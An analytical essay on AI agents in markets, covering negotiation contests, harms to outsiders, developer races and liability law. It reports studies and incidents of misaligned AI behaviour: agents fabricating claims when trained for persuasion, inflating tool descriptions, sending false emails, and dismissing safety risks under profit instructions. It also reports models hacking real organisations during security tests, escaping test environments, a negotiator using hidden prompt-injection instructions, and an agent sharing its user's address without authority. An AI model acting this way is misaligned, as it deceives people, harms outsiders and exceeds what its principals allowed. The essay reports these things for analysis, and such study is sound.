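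Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd analysed a similar contest between rival firms in 1987. An owner can make a manager more aggressive by rewarding sales as well as profit. If the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, every owner does this and the firms produce more, which lowers both prices and profits. Toughness between competing sellers can therefore help buyers, but when a buyer and a seller are tough with each other, they miss deals that both would have wanted.

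The experiments only partly support the idea of a race towards toughness. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a tournament in which 253 people wrote instructions for the same model, GPT-4o-mini. Across some 120,000 negotiations, dominant agents took more of each deal they made, but warm agents made more deals. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse overall. However, one of the agents most successful at taking value used hidden instructions to try to trick its opponents into revealing private information, a kind of attack that was absent from Project Deal.

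Liang and Xu tested whether a principal gains by instructing its agent to be more or less patient than the principal is. When the cost of delay was moderate, seven of nine seller models earned more if their instructions overstated the principal's patience. When the cost was low, no seller model gained on average from instructions that misstated the principal's patience, but five of nine buyer models did better with instructions that understated it. Each comparison changed only one side's patience, so the results don't show where two principals would end up if each adjusted its instructions in response to the other.

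In the same study, delay destroyed 21 to 34 per cent of the possible surplus, because agents took about three rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in theory. The size of this loss depends on the assumption that each extra round reduces a party's gain by 10 to 60 per cent. Agents can exchange offers in seconds, so real losses from delay may be far smaller, and failed deals are probably the greater danger.

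Principals may also be able to avoid the contest if their agents can read each other's code, a possibility Hadfield and Koh raise by citing work by Moshe Tennenholtz. In the example, everyone could use a program that is flexible towards exact copies of itself and tough towards anything else. Two copies would earn $50 each. A principal who switched to another program would face a tough opponent and earn at most $35, so nobody would switch. For this to work, providers would have to let rival agents inspect their programs, which few are likely to do. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, propose using mediators to steer such contests towards better outcomes for everyone.

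### When good agents are cheap

Competition might solve the problem by making good agents affordable to everyone. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the cost of negotiation follows the same trend, an agent as good as one that costs $1.20 a task today will cost about 9 cents a task in one year and less than a cent in two.

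Making good agents cheaper would remove some of the worst harm. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle group and none for the best. The advantage of a better agent is also limited when searching for prices, because once a cheap agent reliably finds the lowest price for a given washing machine, a more expensive agent can't find a lower one.

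Bargaining over a fixed surplus has no such limit, because one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a better model costs 50 cents more per deal and has the effects Anthropic measured. A buyer will pay 50 cents to save $2.45, and a seller will pay it to earn another $2.68. After both upgrade, the price is 23 cents higher than before, and they have spent $1 between them without either having a better agent than the other. A household that keeps its old agent while sellers upgrade pays more than before, even though its agent works as well as it did.

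It is less clear that money will keep buying an advantage. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) finds a gap between private and open-weight models that is far larger than the variation between repeated runs. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) finds that the amount of thinking a model does is the largest influence on its auction results, which would favour users who can pay for more computing. But Liang and Xu found that extra reasoning changed how quickly GPT-5.2 settled, but not the split. In the auction tests, the newer Opus 4.7 scored well below Opus 4.6, even with more thinking time.

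Specialised training may matter more than model size. *Learning to Sell* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to sell several products to several buyers. The model captured 34 per cent of the available surplus, compared with 25 per cent for a trillion-parameter version of Kimi K2.6 and 20 per cent for GPT-5.4. Language models also aren't always the best negotiators. In the tournament reported in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), they lost most of their comparisons with the two strongest conventional programs.

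A small firm could afford to train such an agent, but large sellers have more reason to do it than individual buyers. A dealer that sells 500 cars a year at $20,000 each gains $200,000 from a 2 per cent better price, while a household that buys one car gains $400. A provider could train a buyers' agent for a million households and spread the cost, but it would have to persuade them to pay for an improvement they might not notice.

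Competition between sellers may protect people with weak agents better than cheap negotiating skill does. If a second owner offers the same used machine for $220, the household's agent can turn down any higher price, which leaves at most $20 of the original $100 to negotiate over. The agent has to find the second offer, but cheap agents can become good enough at that kind of task. The protection is weakest where alternatives are hard to compare or switch to, as with jobs and homes, where the sums at stake are often large. It also fails if the sellers' agents keep prices high together.

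*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses proposals to give everyone a basic agent or to match agents with others of similar ability. A basic agent would prevent gross mistakes, but the best agents would still be better. Matching would remove the gap between trading agents but leave everyone with fewer trading partners. A household with a basic agent might also find that no large retailer uses an agent that weak.

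People already bargain on unequal terms, and the same paper leaves open whether inequality between agents is more troubling. It also notes that agents could reduce the power that online platforms have over their users. Outcomes in *Agentic Interactions* varied at least as much between agents as between people haggling over the same car. Some effects of gender and personality reversed when agents negotiated, so some people who haggle badly in person may do well through an agent, and some good hagglers may lose their advantage.

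## Harms to people outside the transaction

People harmed by an agent they never hired cannot put pressure on its provider by cancelling a subscription, and the choices of the provider's customers can make the harm worse.

Suppose a careful agent earns its principal $100 a month and costs outsiders $1, mostly in time shops spend answering its questions. A reckless agent reserves machines at six shops at once, makes up rival offers and floods small sellers with requests. It earns its principal $105 a month and costs outsiders $30.

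| Agent | Customer's gain | Outsiders' loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | $100 | $1 | $99 |
| Reckless | $105 | $30 | $75 |

If both agents charge the same fee, customers who consider only their own results choose the reckless one, and the total falls by $24. Better information would make this worse, because customers who could compare savings accurately would be more likely to choose the reckless agent. To compete, the careful agent's provider would have to charge $5 less.

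The problem remains when the outsiders are customers too. Suppose everyone uses an agent and the harm falls evenly on all users. If all the agents are reckless, each person gains $105 but loses $30 to other people's agents, ending up with $75. If all the agents are careful, each person ends up with $99. Yet any one person gains $5 by choosing a reckless agent, because almost all the harm it does falls on others, so the same person could sensibly buy a reckless agent and vote to ban such agents.

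Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that the people affected could bargain. Outsiders would save $29 if the customer chose the careful agent, so they could pay her $10 to do so and everyone would gain. But if the $30 loss is spread over 3,000 people, each person loses only a cent, too little to be worth negotiating over. Agents make bargaining easier, but outsiders would still need to know in advance whose agent was going to harm them. Courts can instead award damages after the harm occurs.

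### Lenient emissions tests

Private garages in New York State test cars' emissions, and motorists choose which garage to use. A motorist wants her car to pass, while the people who breathe its exhaust need an honest test. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages could compete by being lenient but not by charging less. Motorists whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a loyal customer's repairs are worth far more than the test fee.

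Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjustment for the neighbourhood and the car's model, age and mileage. About 7 per cent of cars fail, so this is roughly one extra pass for every 80 failures. The first nearby competitor had about three times the average effect.

These effects are small, and the researchers inferred leniency from pass rates without observing any cheating. But the pattern is hard to explain in other ways. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition had little effect on cars built from 2001 onwards, whose tests were harder to manipulate, or on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. Competition affected new garages more than established ones, which suggests that newcomers used leniency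 to win customers.

Shleifer (2004) explains in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* how competition can spread misconduct without anyone becoming greedier. He assumes that business owners value ethical conduct and will pay more for it when they are richer. If one factory cuts its costs by employing children, prices fall and so do its competitors' profits. Their owners can then afford less ethical conduct, and some start employing children too. Shleifer expects moral pressure to work best on firms with profits to spare, such as Nike. By the same reasoning, campaigners would have more influence over a highly profitable AI provider than over one that barely covers its costs. Shleifer is more hopeful about the long run, because competition also makes societies richer and more willing to pay for ethical conduct.

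Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, dispute the general claim that competition erodes morality. They find that intense competition does not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who care about consequences, though it may lower the standards of the most ethical suppliers and of non-profits. One reason is that competition makes customers more likely to switch but also reduces the profit on each one. Suppose a provider gains 1,000 customers by being reckless, and each brings $20 in profit. If fiercer competition makes customers four times as likely to switch but cuts the profit on each to $5, the provider gains 4,000 customers and the same $20,000. New York's garages lacked this offset because the state kept their prices up.

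The kind of harm may also matter. In a model by Thanassoulis (2022), markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response, or if firms react to new competitors by specialising. The owner of an agent that wastes two minutes of a shopkeeper's time probably feels little emotion about it, because the owner never sees it happen.

### Training models to win

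In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how a model's honesty changes when its training rewards only success with an audience. They had two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories, with instructions to stay truthful.

A model wrote two versions of a text about each product, candidate or story. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on both and chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the version that most of the simulated people chose. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict their comments.

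After training with text feedback, Qwen beat its untrained version in 50.5 per cent of sales contests, 53.0 per cent of election contests and 57.5 per cent of social media contests. Llama's figures were 55.9, 54.9 and 52.4 per cent. The table shows how often another model, GPT-4o, found harmful content in their messages before and after training.

| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
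|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

One trained model wrote in a sales pitch that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another raised the death toll from 78 to 80 in a post about a bombing.

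El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which sound more dramatic than the absolute changes in their table. They report a 14 per cent rise in Llama's deceptive marketing, which is about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. Llama's social media disinformation fell. Qwen's pitches became less accurate but its sales hardly improved, so deception did not lead to success there. Some readers will also doubt that populist rhetoric is a harm.

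The results also depended on the audience. When the researchers described the simulated people by characteristics such as age and income instead of giving them biographies, misrepresentation still rose by an average of 18 per cent and populism by 19 per cent. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The gains in sales seem to carry over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons. But those people were not spending money, and El and Zou accept that real users may punish false claims that a simulated audience cannot check.

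A later paper, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect. It trained Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The reward depended almost entirely on how far the model moved a simulated juror towards conviction. With a stubborn juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Logical argument also persuaded the juror, but the reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest methods.

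Wei and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage. The best compromise combined instructions about acceptable methods, some training on honest examples, and penalties for misconduct. Providers can therefore make persuasive agents that deceive less, but they may have to give up some persuasiveness.

### Misconduct without special training

Agents already on sale can mislead outsiders without any training of this kind. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) set up a market for software tools that retrieve data from Amazon and Instagram. Each of the ten competing tools had a selling agent that rewrote the tool's description every round, with the sole instruction to get it chosen more often. Buying agents then picked a tool based on the descriptions. The researchers knew from earlier tests which tools could answer each question.

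Sellers built on all five models tested claimed more and more features, including some their tools did not reliably deliver. With four of the models, buyers still found tools that worked. With Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers copied one another's claims until buyers could no longer tell good tools from useless ones by their descriptions. Although the sellers had done what their principals asked, buyers' success on Amazon questions fell from 89 to about 30 per cent, close to the result of choosing at random.

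Competing agents also send each other false information. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails from Andon Labs' vending-machine simulations and classified 12.6 per cent as misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims. The researchers confirmed a dishonest intention in only 15 per cent of the flagged cases where they could read the agent's reasoning. Many of the false claims may therefore have been mistakes, but these do just as much harm to a recipient who believes them. Misconduct also seemed to spread, as an agent that had recently received a misaligned email from a rival had 65 per cent higher odds of sending one back. More capable models behaved no better or worse than others.

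The evidence on whether financial pressure makes agents misbehave is mixed. All ten models in *MemeEconomy* (2026) misbehaved more in economically desperate situations, by an average of 15 percentage points. Li and colleagues found no clear link between misbehavior and falling revenue, but they could measure it for only 196 emails.

Even a routine business instruction can make an agent less careful about other people's safety. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight models on ambiguous warnings from a fictional manufacturer, such as workplace accidents that rose from one to two to four over three quarters. The models recommended telling the board in 74 per cent of cases, but in only 61 per cent when they were instructed to maximise profitability, even though the instruction also warned against missing serious risks. They almost always acknowledged the danger, but more of them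 cited profit as a reason to dismiss it. The instruction raised the rate at which some models dismissed risks by more than 15 percentage points, but barely changed it for three, including Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Break-ins during tests

In 2026, AI agents harmed organisations that had no dealings with them. Anthropic described four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. An outside partner had built security exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

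The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which put a malicious program in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

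Anthropic first called the incidents closer to operational failures, but after a fuller investigation it concluded that the models had also been misaligned. They tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and they were willing to cause harm to finish a task. Anthropic found no sign that they had tried to hide their actions or had any aim beyond the exercise. The $105 agent was reckless in the same way, but the recklessness here was more dangerous. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack anything and additional safeguards are in place.

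Other developers had similar incidents. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during testing, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in a separate test by AISI, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access.

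The incidents show how little the victims could have done as customers. Some could not complain promptly because Anthropic did not discover the January break-in by Opus 4.6 until August, after its first search had missed it. The incidents do not show that competition caused the break-ins, since a monopolist could also have misconfigured a test.

Anthropic responded by notifying those affected, tightening its test environments and giving METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access for an independent investigation. It also recreated parts of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this serious.

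### The race between developers

Better testing takes time, so a developer that does it may fall behind. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has some level of capability, x, and chooses a level of caution, s, from 0 to 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest x − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

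A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe AI at 1 − e. The number e measures enmity, or how much the team minds losing to someone else. Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capabilities, and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses caution s, the follower can accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e) to it. Or it can overtake by reducing its own caution to just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ. It will overtake if

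s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e

The leader's caution is therefore limited to Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses a caution level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. It can be fully cautious if either enmity falls to 0.2 or its lead grows to 0.5.

More teams usually mean more danger, because the leader's margin shrinks. Knowing more about rivals also makes the race more dangerous. Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, meaning each team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. If two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a caution level of 1/2. If they know both capabilities, the leader's average caution falls to 1/3, because teams become reckless when the race is close. With five teams, caution is 1/5 when they know no capabilities, and the leader's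 average is 1/6 when they know them all.

In the model, there is one winner, each competitor chooses its level of caution once, agreement is impossible, and there are no customers, courts or regulators. AI companies, by contrast, sell competing products for years and can change their precautions as they learn. Enmity also depends on whose interests count, since an investor may care a great deal about which company wins while an employee worried about a catastrophe may care very little.

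Later writers have questioned how often these conditions hold. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition can lead companies to spend too little on safety, but that trust and shared benefits can make cooperation worthwhile. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues found that the case for regulation depends partly on how soon someone can win the race, and that suppressing risk-taking can sometimes reduce social welfare. Katja Grace objected in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that a developer gains nothing by winning a race to build something that destroys it. Her objection is consistent with the equation when enmity is low.

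### Slowing down alone or together

Anthropic provided a test of these ideas on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

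Competition evidently leaves room for some voluntary caution. That is compatible with the race model if Anthropic thinks its lead is longer than six weeks or doesn't greatly mind being overtaken. The delay may also not set it back much, since smaller-scale research continues. Holding back new models is probably stronger evidence of restraint, because it means giving up sales.

One company's delay helps outsiders much less. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that a six-week delay by one company would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or at most about 7 per cent of the company's delay. A joint delay could achieve more, and Anthropic's September assessment supports a coordinated approach that outsiders can verify.

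Competition law makes it risky for providers to coordinate. If every provider in the opening example agreed to sell only careful agents, outsiders would gain $29 for each customer, but each customer would lose $5. To those customers, the agreement would look like a cartel that had made the product worse. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that the society could not justify a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself was harmful. Courts are more tolerant of technical safety standards, which leave companies free to compete in other ways.

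The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The lawsuit does not prove that an agreement existed, and since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege more than similar behaviour by competitors. But the threat of a suit could discourage companies from discussing even useful precautions.

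Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption to allow talks about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work did not need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the idea for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), and most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A company that delays on its own needs neither an exemption nor guidance, because the ban covers agreements. Governments can also require every developer to take the same precautions, so that none gains an advantage by skipping them.

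### When buyers reward care

Buyers will choose the careful agent if they eventually bear enough of the harm to outsiders. If a buyer bears a share k of that harm, the careful agent is worth 100 − k to her and the reckless one 105 − 30k, so she prefers the careful agent if k is more than about 17 per cent.

A household that buys one washing machine a decade bears almost none of the harm its agent does to others. A business may bear much more, because a retailer whose agent lies to suppliers has to deal with the same suppliers next month, and a bank whose agent breaks into another company's systems can expect newspapers to name it. Large buyers can also ask for test results and write restrictions into their contracts. They may even protect outsiders while protecting themselves, because an agent that ignores limits during a security test might also ignore its principal's spending limit. These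 interests no longer overlap when the misconduct benefits the buyer, as it did for the sellers with inflated tool descriptions.

Some evidence from ordinary companies supports this more hopeful view. A study summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) found that firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Firms that misbehaved went on to do worse in their markets, but the effect was significant only where they faced competition. However, injured workers work for the firm and can often leave, so they are not outsiders in the way a hacked company is.

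AI providers seem able to improve in this area while competing hard. Anthropic found that its models' tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence had generally declined over time, and it credits changes in training. Buyers who care about honesty also have real alternatives, since the models differed so much in the experiments by So and by Tang and colleagues. But buyers need to know about those differences, and few providers have a reason to advertise how their agents treat strangers.

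Public reputation works best when someone can trace the harm, as a company may well do when it finds an intruder in its database. Suppose recklessness adds $2 million a year to a provider's profit, and a scandal would cost it $30 million. If the chance of exposure is 10 per cent a year, the expected annual loss is $3 million, which is more than the provider gains by being reckless. If the same damage is spread across a million shops, each losing a few cents' worth of time, the chance of exposure might be 2 per cent. The expected loss then falls to $600,000, and recklessness is profitable.

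## Liability for what an agent does

Customers who care only about their own results won't punish a provider for harming strangers. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, can give the provider a reason to be careful, because it turns the stranger's loss into a cost to the provider. How well this works depends largely on what a victim has to prove and whether whoever owes the money can pay.

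### Negligence and strict liability

Suppose an agent runs small online shops for its users. Each shop has a 2 per cent chance a year that the agent causes an outsider a $10,000 loss, for instance by selling goods the shop doesn't have. For $40 a shop, the provider could add checks that cut the chance to 1 per cent. The checks would prevent $100 of expected harm per shop, so they are well worth having. But a provider that pays for none of the harm saves $40 a shop by leaving them out.

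Courts can make it pay under two main rules. Under strict liability, the provider pays for any harm its agent causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care, which in this example means leaving out the checks. The economist Steven Shavell compared the rules in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) and showed that both produce the right amount of care if courts make no mistakes. The provider's yearly cost per shop is lower with the checks in both cases:

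| Rule | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $200 in damages | $40 for checks + $100 in damages = $140 |
| Negligence | $200 in damages | $40 for checks |

The rules differ in how many people use the agent. Suppose it costs $60 a year to run, or $100 to run carefully, and even when run carefully does $100 of expected harm to outsiders. A competitive provider would charge $100 under negligence and $200 under strict liability, where the price includes the harm. A user who values the agent at $180 would buy it under negligence but not under strict liability. Each such purchase makes society $20 worse off, because the cost and expected harm total $200.

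Strict liability, in turn, gives victims too little reason to limit their own risky activity. A business that always gets its money back, for example, has little reason to stop paying unknown shops in advance. Shavell found that neither strict liability nor negligence gets both sides to limit risky activity as much as they should.

Claims are also easier to prove under strict liability. A victim has to show only that the agent caused the loss, whereas under negligence she must also show what the provider should have done differently, and most of the evidence is inside the company. But a provider gains more from being careful under negligence, because the checks free it from all liability, while under strict liability they only halve it. Suppose that, under either rule, victims win only 30 per cent of the claims they should win. The checks then save the provider $60 under negligence, which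 is more than they cost, but only $30 under strict liability, which is less.

### When the provider can't pay

A provider is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages a court could award. Suppose each victim of the shop agent can collect only $3,000 of the $10,000. Under strict liability, the checks cut the provider's expected payments from $60 to $30. But the checks cost $40, so the provider skips them, even though they would still prevent $100 of harm.

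It will also sell too many agents. It pays $60 in running costs and expects to pay $60 in damages, so it can charge $120 for an agent whose full cost, including the harm, is $260. Shavell described both effects in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Even a company with substantial assets can be judgment-proof, or unable to pay all the damages it owes, if many claims arrive at once. Copies of one model can all go wrong together, which human shop managers rarely do. Suppose the provider has 10,000 users and $30 million in assets, and a faulty update could make every shop cheat someone in the same week. The claims would total $100 million, and each victim would collect $3,000. The provider would need $40 million in assets before strict liability made the checks worthwhile.

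Under negligence, $20 million would be enough, so this provider would add the checks. That advantage disappears if victims can prove carelessness only half the time. A company can also deliberately make itself judgment-proof by running its agents through a subsidiary that owns very little. Requiring insurance is one answer to this.

### A fraud nobody asked for

Deciding that somebody should pay for the harm an agent causes doesn't settle who should pay. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, now Microsoft's AI chief, proposed testing an AI by telling it to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Kolt uses this instruction, and so do Hadfield and Koh. Suppose an agent given this instruction advertises washing machines that don't exist and takes $10,000 from a laundrette. The user never asked for a fraud and never saw the listing. By the time the laundrette complains, the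 agent has spent the money on advertising.

| Who might pay | The laundrette's best argument | The main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The agent made a contract for him and broke it | He may have no money left |
| A deployer, if a business ran the shop | It should have supervised its agent | Nobody has settled how much supervision is enough |
| The provider | It built an agent that cheats | The loss is purely financial and the provider may not have foreseen it |
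| The agent | It committed the fraud | It isn't a legal person and owns nothing |

The laundrette's easiest claim is under contract law. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The user therefore owes the laundrette its machines or its money back, regardless of what he knew.

A claim for fraud is harder, because fraud requires that someone knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. The user knew nothing about the listing. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over trades between automated systems, Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. That test works for a program with fixed rules, but no programmer wrote a rule telling this agent to list made-up washing machines. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) propose to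 avoid the problem by judging AI systems by what they do, much as courts ask whether a driver's conduct was reasonable without asking what she intended.

### Did the agent have authority?

A principal is usually liable for what an agent does within the authority the principal gave it. Kolt asks how far that authority goes when someone tells an AI agent to make a million dollars. The user may have authorised it to trade on any website, or custom may imply limits the user never mentioned. It is also unclear when the agent should have asked for the user's consent, and whether it could delegate part of the job to another agent.

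Courts have been strict with human principals. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), a clerk at an English law firm tricked a client into signing her property over to him. The House of Lords made the firm pay because dealing with such clients was the clerk's job, even though he had acted entirely for his own benefit. By that standard, the laundrette has a strong case against the user, since the agent's job was to sell things and the proceeds were meant for the user.

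Gabison and Xian see two obstacles to applying such rules to software. First, agency requires both sides to agree, and a language model can't meaningfully consent. Second, principals are automatically liable for employees but usually not for independent contractors, and courts distinguish the two partly by how much control the principal had. A user who sets a goal and leaves every step to the agent somewhat resembles a contractor's client. If liability depends on control, the user can reduce his exposure by supervising the agent less.

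Two other kinds of claim work against that incentive. A principal can be liable for choosing an agent without checking whether it was fit for the job, and for failing to supervise it. Gabison and Xian would treat the choice of the first AI agent as the user's selection. If that agent passes work to others, failing to control them is more likely to count as poor supervision. The user in the fraud case could therefore be negligent for not looking at his shop for three months. Negligence is harder to judge if the agent misled him, since he may have looked and seen only good news.

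A small case shows how an agent can exceed its authority while doing roughly what its user asked. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home* retells Matt Robb's account of letting Meta's agent Muse handle messages about a used keyboard he was selling. Muse accepted a lower price, sent a buyer the Toronto technology reviewer's address and, when the buyer arrived, told him Robb was home. Robb was out and knew nothing about it. He says he then told Muse to stop sharing his address, but it shared the address again when friends tested it.

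The buyer had good reason to rely on those messages, which came from Robb's own account in the first person. A court might well hold Robb to the price. But the address put Robb himself at risk, and rules that make principals answer for their agents can't help him with that, though a claim against Meta could.

### Could anyone have foreseen it?

A provider isn't negligent if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Hadfield and Koh describe a model that researchers trained to put security flaws into computer code. It also began to suggest that people with marriage troubles hire an assassin. If training on one narrow task can have such unrelated effects, a provider may truthfully say in its defence that it didn't expect a particular crime.

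Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks that legal scholars have exaggerated this problem. He argues that AI mostly resembles other products and that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, needs adjustments rather than a new system. Courts don't normally require a defendant to have foreseen the exact accident, only harm of that general kind. The fraud case is therefore easier than the assassin case, because a provider whose agents sell things for profit can foresee that some will lie to buyers, especially now that researchers have repeatedly seen agents do so in simulated markets.

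Herbosch also distinguishes people who choose to rely on an AI system, such as the driver of an autonomous car, from people exposed to one unknowingly, such as a hospital patient. The user chose his agent and could have set limits on it. The laundrette had no such control, so its claim against the provider ought to be stronger than the user's.

A claim can fail because the victim can't prove causation, even if the provider was plainly careless. In the shop example, the agent causes a loss in 2 per cent of cases without the checks and 1 per cent with them. Half the victims of a careless provider would therefore have lost their money anyway, and no one can tell which half. Civil courts usually require a victim to show that carelessness more likely than not caused the loss. A chance of exactly 50 per cent isn't enough, so every claim fails and the provider skips the checks. The earlier calculation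 for negligence assumed that victims could prove causation.

Herbosch points out that doctors' patients have the same difficulty, because a patient who received poor treatment might not have recovered with good treatment either. Some American courts award these patients damages in proportion to their lost chance of recovery. If courts did the same for the shops, each victim would get $5,000, and a careless provider would expect to pay 2 per cent of that, or $100. That equals the harm its carelessness causes, and it is enough to make the $40 checks worthwhile.

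### Should the provider pay?

Many scholars would treat a faulty agent as a defective product, which usually means strict liability. Gabison and Xian explain that a US victim can then sue any company in the supply chain over a bad design, a manufacturing fault or an inadequate warning. But the more autonomous agents become, the more they resemble services, and courts normally require proof of negligence for those. Herbosch would count inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. On that view, the shop agent's provider might be strictly liable if the agent learned from examples that rewarded sales and ignored complaints.

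Even so, product liability would probably not help the laundrette. In the United States it mainly covers injury and property damage, and courts generally leave purely financial losses to contract law. This excludes most of the harm a shopping or trading agent can do to a stranger.

Gabison and Xian also describe a more general test, which puts liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose the user could halve the risk by reading every listing himself, which would take 20 hours a year, or $600 if he values his time at $30 an hour. The provider could halve it for $40, so the provider should be liable. But if the user told the agent to do whatever it takes, he should be liable, because he could have left those words out at no cost.

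In principle it may not matter whom the law holds liable. If the user were liable, the checks would save him $100, so he would pay the provider $40 to add them. Gabison and Xian accept this argument, which comes from Coase, but note that legislators and courts must first make clear who is liable unless the parties agree otherwise. The user must also know the risk, because one who thinks the chance of fraud is close to zero will buy the cheaper agent without the checks.

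Providers have been using contracts to shift the risk onto users. After Meta bought Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, Moltbook's new terms made users solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do, according to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. Such a clause doesn't bind the laundrette, which never agreed to it, but it may stop a user who has compensated the laundrette from recovering the money from the provider. That could remove the provider's reason to add the checks.

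### Could the agent pay?

In 1992, Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI system could be a legal person. A legal person, such as a company, can own property, make contracts and be sued. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, partly because manufacturers could use the idea to escape responsibility.

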